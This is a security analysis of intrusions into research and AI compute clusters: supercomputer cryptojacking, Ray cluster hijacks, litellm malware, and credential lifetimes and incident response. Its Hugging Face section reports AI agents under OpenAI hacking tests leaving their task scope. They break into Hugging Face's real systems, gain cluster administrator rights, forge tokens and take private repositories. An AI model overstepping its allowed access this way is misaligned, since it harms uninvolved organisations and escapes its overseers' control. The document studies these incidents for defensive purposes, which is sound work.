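In May 2020, attackers used stolen SSH access to break into supercomputing centres across Europe. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) reports nearly a dozen affected centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*, the research centre at Jülich took three systems offline and the technical university in Dresden took down one. These machines served many sciences besides machine learning, but people log in to them much as they do to a university's GPU cluster.

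Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 3,000 processor cores and 400 users, half of them students. Late on 11 May, staff received an email about trouble at ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which was about 40 times the size of Balena. By the next afternoon, they had found that one of the affected accounts also gave access to Balena.

At 18:04 that day, Balena's administrator saw no sign that the intruder had become root. Less than 21 hours later, the administrator had concluded that the machine was compromised, and the team took it offline until 22 May. Davenport's team never found out how the intruder gained root on the affected systems, and Davenport writes that, outside classified circles, people still don't know.

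Davenport told the university at the time that the attackers had probably come in through other centres where Bath's users had accounts. There was strong evidence that the attack had reached Germany before Britain, and it had probably entered Britain through ARCHER. Bath is therefore a good documented example of lateral movement between institutions through people with accounts at both. There is less evidence for the rest of the attack chain. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* notes that the centres hadn't published details, and that Cado Security, a security company, inferred the use of stolen SSH logins from malware samples.

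Those samples came from the security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres. ESET's *European supercomputers hacked to mine cryptocurrency* (2020) reports that the team examined two incidents, which may or may not have been related, and found that the attackers had used the machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. EGI (2020) had no evidence that its own centres were affected.

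Davenport and others doubted that mining was the real purpose and thought it might be camouflage. They found signs of preparatory work on Balena, but no evidence to show whether the intruder had taken anything. Someone who wanted to steal research could well have started mining to distract investigators. But ordinary criminals also use stolen processors for mining, and nobody has published evidence of a second motive.

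Staff at another British supercomputer, Isambard, suggested disabling all SSH keys, which they thought had probably spread the attack, but Davenport worried about the disruption to users. Bath made everyone who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May change their university password, which doesn't stop a stolen key from working. Davenport's timeline doesn't mention a general withdrawal of SSH keys.

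The Flemish supercomputing centre (VSC) was stricter. In *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020), it told users that it would revoke every key uploaded before that date, although its checks had found nothing abnormal. This was probably the better choice, given how quickly Bath's assessment had changed.

### Ray clusters in 2024 and 2025

Ray is open-source software that spreads a program's work over many machines, and AI companies often use it to train and run models. Its developers at Anyscale intended it for closed networks, so it doesn't check the identity of people who submit jobs. If the owner of a Ray cluster exposes it to the internet, anyone who finds it can run code there without a secret. In these attacks, the intruders entered the clusters this way and obtained secrets afterwards.

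The Israeli security company Oligo described the first wave of attacks on Ray servers in March 2024, and in November 2025 it found different attackers using the same method. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that the number of Ray servers visible on the internet had risen from a few thousand to more than 200,000. Oligo had confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys set up by researchers.

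Once inside, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every working machine in the cluster. They needed no further secret, because Ray is designed to run code on all the machines. One cluster had more than a thousand machines, and Lumelsky and Elbaz estimated that renting it would cost over $3 million a year.

The attackers mainly wanted this computing power to mine cryptocurrency. They looked for powerful Nvidia A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour, and shut down other criminals' mining programs on the same machines. A thief with a cloud key can start new GPU machines, as the attacker in Sysdig's case did, but the new charges appear on the owner's bill. The owner of a hijacked cluster is already paying for the machines, so the theft may be harder to notice.

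Lumelsky and Elbaz report several kinds of secret and data on the compromised clusters, with different evidence for each:

| What was on the clusters | What the attackers did with it |
|---|---|
| Database passwords in job settings | Copied them, including one with full control of a production database |
| Cloud keys and other tokens | Searched for AWS credentials; no reported use elsewhere |
| Access to AWS roles | No reported use |
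| Model weights | Could have copied them; no reported theft |
| An archive of one company's code, models and datasets | Could have copied it; no reported theft |

Oligo's researchers found many of the cloud keys and tokens themselves while examining the machines. An attacker who controlled the same machines could have found them too, but that isn't evidence that one did. The archive took up 240 gigabytes on a shared network drive. Lumelsky and Elbaz gave its unpacked size in petabytes, but that is probably a mistake, because compression would have had to shrink the data by a factor of several thousand.

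The archive is the clearest example of how close such attackers can get to a company's most valuable work. They controlled a machine that could read years of the company's code and models, but the only thing they are reported to have done with it is mine Monero. They may have copied the archive without Oligo seeing it. It is also possible that people who make money automatically from thousands of machines rarely look at what is on each one.

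The attackers also added their own SSH key to the root account on some machines. They might still be able to log in to those machines even if the cluster's owner blocked job submissions from the internet and replaced every stolen password.

### Hugging Face in July 2026

The best-documented intrusion into clusters at an AI company happened at Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that hostile code ran on a worker, a program that processes datasets uploaded by users. The attackers took cloud and cluster credentials there and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They were AI agents running on OpenAI models. OpenAI was testing the models on hacking tasks, and the agents were apparently trying to find the solutions.

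Hugging Face published a much fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published its own technical report in August. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, although the earliest took place outside its systems. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside those systems, according to an extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

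The table combines OpenAI's report with noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary that gives the exact times in UTC.

| Time | Step | Secret that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Agents find 14 users' credentials in a public dataset | None |
| 11 July | Code runs on a worker | Users' credentials, together with software flaws |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Agents become root on the machine beneath a worker | Temporary cloud credentials, exchanged for Kubernetes tokens |
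| 11 July, 21:23 | That machine joins the company's private network | VPN key |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator rights over several clusters | Credential of a shared connector |
| 12 July | Agents download a private file from a user's account | Token forged with Hugging Face's signing key |
| 13 July | Agents enter private code repositories | Source-code access key |

About 44% of the recorded actions took place on 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

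The connector, part of a tool for managing access to Hugging Face's clusters, made the largest difference because someone had mistakenly given its account full administrator rights. A worker's service-account token was enough to read the connector's credential. As a result, a program that processes strangers' files could act as an administrator of several clusters.

Another agent gained much less access from a worker on the same kind of machine because it used a different secret. It used the host machine's temporary credentials, which let it read details of that machine and its own container, but Kubernetes denied its request for the cluster's secrets.

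The agents listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations through the connector, but this doesn't mean they entered all of them. OpenAI describes them creating containers in two connected clusters, one with full access to the machine underneath. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions one worker, while OpenAI counted 41 workers on which the agents ran code. noze mentions a group of 11 machines under the agents' control, which could be consistent with OpenAI's figure, since one machine can run several workers.

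Tailscale, whose software ran Hugging Face's private network, reports that the agents read a store of 136 keys. One was a reusable key for adding automated machines to the network, and the agents used it to add 181 machines. noze says the agents reached 181 machines, not that they added them. Tailscale is probably right, because it makes the enrolment software.

Hugging Face accepted connections to its code repositories only from its own network, but the agents got past this restriction by using the stolen network key to add an outside machine to that network. They also collected credentials for several cloud environments and for the company's messaging service. One agent confirmed that a pair of cloud storage keys worked and identified the bucket they opened, but OpenAI doesn't describe the bucket's contents.

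### What the agents took from Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Customers' other models, datasets and applications were unaffected.

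This conclusion is based on more than a lack of suspicious log entries. noze reports that the company compared its published software with the expected checksums and found no changes. The agents had read an internal database, but network traffic records ruled out a bulk copy.

OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. It also reports that they changed a private repository and submitted the change for approval, though nobody merged it and the branch was later deleted. But noze writes that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. The review may have covered only what remained after the deletion. Either way, the change didn't reach any software that Hugging Face released.

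The two companies' accounts support each other on the central point. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own response. But both companies had reasons to present the incident favourably, and noze points out that no independent forensic analysis of Hugging Face's systems was public.

None of the accounts reports the theft of model weights, but the agents weren't looking for weights, so this is poor evidence that weights were out of reach. On 12 July they used a token they had made themselves with Hugging Face's signing key to download the 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Such a token can serve the same purpose as a stolen one, and the file's owner had no secret to revoke. An attacker who wanted a customer's private model might have been able to take it the same way.

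Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials, and advised all its users to replace their tokens as a precaution. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had left pieces of the hacking test all over its systems, and staff rebuilt any machine where they couldn't tell these pieces from real malware.

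### Spread through Kubernetes in the litellm attack

The March 2026 malware in litellm contained code to spread across a Kubernetes cluster using a service-account token, automating part of what the agents did at Hugging Face. Datadog Security Labs describes this as turning a package compromise into a cluster compromise.

Nobody seems to have published a case in which the malware spread through a victim's Kubernetes cluster. The Hacker News (2026) and Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* describe what the Kubernetes code was built to do, but don't report that it did so in any victim's cluster. Unit 42 makes the stronger claim that the campaign's attacks "establish persistent backdoors for lateral movement across clusters", but doesn't identify a cluster where the malware spread. Wiz saw TeamPCP running code in victims' containers on AWS, but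 the attackers did that themselves with stolen keys rather than through the malware.

The litellm malware could have spread without anyone announcing it, though on many gateways the service account probably had too few permissions for that. The Hugging Face case shows that both outcomes are realistic. One agent's request for the cluster's secrets failed there, but other agents created privileged containers, as the litellm malware was written to do.

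### Routes and aims

The table compares how attackers got from one system to the next.

| Case | First machine known | How they went further | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, 2020 | For Bath, another centre's computer | SSH access between centres; an unknown flaw to become root | Processors, though Davenport doubts it |
| Ray, 2024 and 2025 | Server in the cluster | Ray's scheduler, without a secret | Processors; some passwords |
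| Hugging Face, 2026 | Server that processes datasets | Cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, a connector's credential and a network key | Solutions to hacking tests |
| litellm, March 2026 | Any machine that ran the package | Kubernetes token, if it had enough rights | Secrets |

None of the intruders in these cases is known to have been after model weights. The Ray attackers could reach some but appear to have ignored them. The agents at Hugging Face searched for particular files and took little else from customers. Criminals who want processors can attack indiscriminately and with little stealth, because any machine is useful to them. Someone who wanted a particular model would probably have to work more like the agents, using one secret to find the next until they reached the right storage.

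At Hugging Face, software agents carried out thousands of steps over a weekend. Several security systems raised alerts, but nobody connected them quickly enough to stop the intrusion. The agents had unusual advantages, including an unreleased model and many copies working together. Most thieves in 2026 probably couldn't have matched them, although the UK institute's tests suggest that the cost of such an attempt is falling.

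Secrets found on servers, in particular, gave attackers extensive further access. There is much less evidence about researchers' own computers. No publicly reported intrusion has been traced from malware on a researcher's laptop to a cluster used for training models, even though the SSH key on such a laptop often gives access to one. In 2020 the attackers appear to have stolen university members' logins, but it isn't known whether they copied them from personal computers or from another centre's machines.

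Investigators at a cluster may be unable to settle that question. They can see that someone logged in with a valid key, and often the address the connection came from. But as Davenport points out, an administrator cannot find out which machines hold the private key.

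## How long stolen secrets stay usable

A thief can use a stolen secret only while the service still accepts it. Three lengths of time, all counted from the theft, decide whether that happens:

- d, the delay before the thief first uses the secret
- L, its remaining life, after which it expires by itself
- r, the time the owner takes to revoke it

The secret is useful to the thief only if

d < L and d < r

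If so, the thief has access for the shorter of L and r, minus d. L is the credential's remaining life when it is stolen, so a twelve-hour credential stolen after ten hours has an L of two hours.

### The October attack as an example

According to the times Wang and Martin give, the October attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials by about 16:10 UTC, four and a half hours after the package was uploaded at 11:40. If a machine installed the package immediately, the malware ran only once, and every secret on the machine was brand new, those secrets would have been about four and a half hours old by then.

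| Secret | Expires | At 16:10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour session | 12:40 | Dead for three and a half hours |
| Twelve-hour session | 23:40 | Works for another seven and a half hours |
| Key with no expiry | Never | Works until the owner revokes it |

If the owner discovered the attack the next morning and revoked everything at 08:00, the thief could have used the permanent key for almost 16 hours. The twelve-hour session would have expired on its own less than eight hours after the theft.

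The delay was shorter for people who installed the package later. Someone who started one of the hostile Docker images at 14:20, just before LiteLLM removed them, had 1 hour 50 minutes until 16:10, so a one-hour session would still have expired before then.

Four and a half hours is not a safe figure to plan around, though, because it is based only on the attempts that investigators noticed. The attacker may have tried other secrets sooner.

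### Faster and slower thieves

In the tests with planted keys, some thieves used a key within two minutes of copying it. At that speed, a one-hour limit on a key's lifetime rarely prevents the first use.

The next table gives the chance that a secret still works when the thief first tries it, if the theft happens at a random point in the secret's life and nobody revokes the secret. The last column uses a three-week delay as an example because Wiz found that thieves reused some tokens weeks after the theft.

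| Secret | First use after 2 minutes | After 4.5 hours | After 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour session | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Twelve-hour session | 99.7% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Token with a 90-day life | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 77% |
| Key with no expiry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Short sessions still limit how much a thief can download, even one who acts quickly. A 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to download at one gigabit per second, but more than three hours at 100 megabits per second. Download tools usually fetch a file that large in parts, and each part needs valid credentials, so a thief on the slower connection would probably end up with an incomplete model.

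But a few minutes can be enough to create access that lasts. The attacker in Sysdig's case had an administrator's key after eight minutes. In another case, Wiz saw an intruder who already had a hidden administrator account create an extra key for a real, active administrator. A new key on an employee's account is harder to spot than a new user. Once a thief has created lasting access, the intrusion doesn't end when the original secret expires or is revoked.

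### Malware that stays on the machine

The October backdoor collected fresh credentials every hour. The malware also stole them every time Python started, according to Endor Labs, so it could have collected new ones much more often on a busy training server.

Suppose the machine infected at 11:40 was still infected at 16:10. The latest hourly theft would have been at 15:40, and a one-hour credential issued then would have worked until 16:40, so the one-hour limit would not have protected the owner as it did in the first table.

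With malware like this, the thief's access lasts until someone removes the malware and the last stolen credential expires. If the owner cleaned the machine at 18:00, the last hourly theft would have been at 17:40. One-hour credentials would have stopped working by 18:40, but twelve-hour ones could have lasted until 05:40 the next morning. Short credential lifetimes still help, but only if someone finds the malware.

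A thief can also use one stolen secret to keep getting new ones. The October attacker stole the GitHub tokens of LiteLLM's engineers more than ten days before using them for the release. If those tokens had expired after eight hours, they would have been useless by then. But the attacker also had the master key to LiteLLM's agent platform, and could probably have used it to get fresh tokens.

### How long owners take to revoke

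Owners are often slow to revoke secrets, even after a warning. GitGuardian's 2024 report found that more than 90% of the working secrets the company had seen in public code still worked five days after it emailed the people responsible. Only 2.6% stopped working within an hour.

GitGuardian also retested secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022. About 70% still worked when it tested them for its 2025 report, and 64% still worked for its 2026 report.

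A company would probably respond to an attack faster than these figures suggest. Many secrets in public code belong to abandoned hobby projects, and some people ignore emails from a security company they have never heard of. But someone whose secrets are stolen by malware may get no email at all.

Companies with paying customers also miss secrets when they replace credentials. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes six companies and projects that disclosed leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October. One was Zeabur, a small hosting company whose administrator tokens had no expiry and had not changed since January 2024. Zeabur replaced its credentials after a breach in August 2026 but overlooked these tokens. In mid-October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment-variable records from 321,810 customer accounts.

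From 9 September to 7 October, someone used stolen service-account credentials to copy internal data from TiDB Cloud, a database service. If those credentials had expired after a week, the access would have ended at least three weeks earlier, unless the thief had a way to renew them.

Customers of a hosting company can't revoke a stolen key in time if they don't know about the theft. Railway, another of the six, told all its customers on 21 October to replace every environment variable they had stored there. A training team that had put its Hugging Face token in Railway's settings would have had to replace it even if its own machines were clean.

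Sometimes the owner can't say when the exposure began. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that a bug in its gateway could write customers' API keys to logs in readable form, and gave the duration as "unknown".

Slow revocation matters because thieves don't use all stolen credentials at once. TeamPCP checked some within hours, but Wiz saw GitHub tokens stolen in May reused only weeks later, in manual intrusions to steal data. The delay is better established than Wiz's view that different groups were responsible, because investigators can compare the dates of theft and use but have to infer who the attackers were.

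Resale could explain some of the delay. According to Wiz, TeamPCP once listed about 4,000 stolen private code repositories for sale, and buyers need time to find a seller and look through what they bought. Whatever the reason, a stolen token isn't necessarily safe to keep just because its owner sees no misuse in the first few days.

### Temporary cloud credentials

Replacing a permanent cloud key with temporary credentials reduces the time a thief can use a stolen copy from years to hours. On a cloud machine, the provider's software renews the temporary credentials during a training job without anyone having to log in.

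Short-lived credentials are harder to set up for jobs that run outside the cloud account holding the data. A university cluster or a rented GPU server may have no metadata service for that account, so another system has to verify the job's identity each time. If that system relies on a permanent key stored on the cluster, an intruder can still steal a secret that doesn't expire.

Renewal can also fail. A five-day job needs at least 120 one-hour sessions or ten twelve-hour sessions. If one renewal fails, the job may be unable to save its next checkpoint, and the team could lose hours of expensive computing. Teams therefore have a reason to choose the longest session AWS allows or to go back to a permanent key.

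Malware writers have adapted to temporary credentials. Wiz reports that in June 2026, attackers in a campaign they called Miasma added collectors for the Google Cloud and Azure metadata services to the published code of the Shai-Hulud worm. The same kind of theft already worked on AWS.

AWS has no built-in way to cancel a single copied session that uses temporary credentials. An administrator can block every session of the role that began before a chosen time, but this also cuts off legitimate jobs using the role until they obtain new credentials.

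### Publishing without stored tokens

Trusted publishing, which leaves no long-lived token on the build machine, suits software releases better than training. A training job on a private cluster may not run on a build provider that the platform accepts, in which case the team has to pass the finished weights to a separate build job. The token Hugging Face issues for trusted publishing lasts one hour, and uploading 140 gigabytes in that time requires a sustained speed of about 310 megabits per second. A team with a slower connection would need to split the upload or obtain another token partway through.

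Thieves have found ways around this defence. Wiz reports that the version of TeamPCP's malware from April and May 2026 took short-lived identity tokens directly from the memory of build machines. It also exploited mistakes in GitHub settings to plant malicious files in the caches that later build jobs reuse. Thieves can also use older upload tokens that a project forgot to revoke, as they probably did with mistralai.

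### Fine-grained tokens

A fine-grained Hugging Face token limits what a thief can reach, but doesn't change how long the stolen token works. In the October example, a token that could only read one base model and write to one output repository would still have worked at 16:10, but the thief couldn't have used it to copy the team's other models.

Someone has to work out those permissions before the job starts. If a researcher adds a second private dataset to an overnight run and forgets to update the token, the run will fail when it tries to download the data. Using a separate token for each project also gives teams more tokens to track and revoke. They may respond by choosing the "Full Access" preset, which removes most of the benefit.

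LiteLLM's agents had an unlimited owner's token, which illustrates the harm of skipping this work. Their platform was experimental, and people are probably less careful with permissions in experiments than in systems that customers use.

A stolen token with narrow permissions can still do serious damage if it allows writing to something valuable. A thief who can update one popular model could replace it, which may be worse than reading fifty obscure ones.

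### Logins tied to a device

Some logins use a private key stored in a security key, phone or computer chip that doesn't let software copy it. The owner usually has to touch the device or enter a PIN to log in. Malware can copy every file on a laptop without obtaining this private key, so the thief can't use it later from another computer.

A security key that requires a touch doesn't work for unattended training jobs, because no one is there to touch it. A team can use the key for a researcher's SSH login and then give the job a narrow, short-lived credential, but malware can still steal that credential. Configuring the key to approve requests without a touch makes automation possible, but it also lets malware make requests for as long as it runs on the same machine.

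Login security usually fails after the user logs in, when a thief copies the token or cookie that the service has issued. The thief then doesn't need the device used to log in, as LiteLLM and CircleCI both found.

A defence that slows routine work is also likely to come under pressure, as LiteLLM's device rule for releases did in the week of the attack.

### Waiting before installing new packages

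Companies can also avoid some thefts by refusing packages that have been public for less than 24 hours. Wiz recommends this rule because researchers now find many malicious packages well within that time. It would have blocked the malicious litellm packages of both March and October.

Waiting also delays security fixes. The security company Penligent cites Sysdig's finding that attackers began exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM's gateway 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub's database listed it. Even if LiteLLM had released the fix at the moment of the listing, a one-day wait would have left only about 12 hours to install it, and a three-day wait would have left the company exposed for a day and a half. For most training machines, which outsiders can't reach directly, a one-day wait seems worthwhile.

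### Why LiteLLM's reforms after March did not prevent October

LiteLLM introduced a new release system on 30 March, six days after the first attack. LiteLLM said the system was meant to limit what each package could access, keep fewer secrets in environment variables, avoid compromised packages and prevent tampering with releases. The company moved releases to a separate repository and adopted trusted publishing. It also planned to add signed records of where each release came from.

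These were sensible responses to the theft of a PyPI token in March, but the October attacker took a different route. A review that LiteLLM published on 30 October, *What we are changing after October 21*, sets out to explain why the hardening after March failed. The company's earlier account of the attack supplies much of the answer:

| Reform after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Fewer secrets in the build system | Hostile build jobs still found engineers' GitHub tokens and secrets for other internal systems |
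| Separate release repository with strict approvals | The owner's token could switch the restrictions off |
| No stored PyPI token | PyPI trusted the release system, which the attacker had redirected |
| Signed record of origin | The real release system signed the malicious package |

The reforms concentrated on the release system, but the first stolen secret belonged to LiteLLM's agent platform. The company's list of announcements dates the platform's public preview to 8 May, more than five weeks after the new release system, so a review of release secrets in March would have had no reason to consider it. The company created a new path around existing protections when it connected the platform to GitHub with an owner's token.

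Formal audits didn't catch the problem either. When LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 report, a common type of security audit, on 8 September, the master key had been exposed for 104 days. Such an audit usually checks a company's procedures over a set period and doesn't test every key it has ever issued, so the auditors may still have done their work properly.

Wang says the attack illustrates the risk of not replacing a key that may have leaked. The key was first used after 136 days (d). No expiry had stopped it by then, and someone had forgotten to revoke it, so r never occurred. A 90-day expiry would have prevented that first use even without revocation.

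After October, the company began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. In November it stopped using a stored key to sign its Docker images, according to LiteLLM. This leaves one less secret to steal, but wouldn't have stopped the October attack by itself, because an attacker who controls the release system can use it to sign a malicious image. Limiting what an organisation owner's token can change would address the method used in October more directly.

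### The order of response

The condition makes it tempting to revoke every secret the moment someone discovers malware. There are two reasons to isolate the infected machine first.

Some malware deletes files when its stolen tokens stop working. In November 2025, GitLab's researchers found that the Shai-Hulud 2 worm tried to destroy the user's files if it could no longer use GitHub or npm. They warned that revoking many stolen tokens at once could trigger deletions on thousands of machines. In 2026, Wiz found that TeamPCP's later malware came with programs that similarly wiped files after a token was revoked.

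Socket links the October 2026 malware in Tensorlake's JavaScript library to the Shai-Hulud family. Anyone who installed the infected version should therefore assume that revoking a token could trigger a deletion. On a training server, this might destroy checkpoints that took weeks to produce. If the machines in a cluster share home directories, malware running on one machine could delete a researcher's files on all of them.

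Malware that is still running can also steal replacement tokens and keys. If a victim of the October litellm attack had issued new keys and saved them on the same machine, the next hourly theft would have taken those too.

Isolation needs to stop the malware as well as its network connection. The malware may be unable to tell a revoked token from a broken network, so unplugging the cable could trigger the same response as revoking the token. Pausing a cloud machine and copying its disk avoids this and preserves evidence. For a laptop, switching off the power is probably safest, although it loses whatever was in memory.

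The owner should then revoke the secrets from a clean computer, starting with those that can create other secrets or change permissions, such as cloud administrators' keys and GitHub owners' tokens. The owner has to revoke every secret the machine could reach, which may be many more than those in files on its disk, and also end browser sessions and remove any keys or accounts the thief has added. New secrets should be issued last, and only to rebuilt or checked machines. Aqua replaced its secrets over several days, which may have given the attackers a chance to copy the new ones.

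Isolating one known machine takes minutes, so the delay matters little if the thief waits hours to use the stolen secrets. It may take much longer if the machine belongs to a contractor who is asleep, or if nobody knows which of 200 machines ran the package. In that case it's usually better to revoke the most powerful secrets immediately and accept the risk of deletion, because a team can restore deleted files from a backup but can't take back a copied model. The decision is harder if the only copy of a valuable checkpoint is on the infected machine.

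The response also depends on someone being available. The October release came out at 4:40 in the morning in California, which delayed the removal of the Docker images. Wang recounts that as soon as LiteLLM suspected a break-in to its GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker hadn't touched. That stopped ordinary work, but the company didn't have to decide which engineers' tokens were safe before cutting off access.
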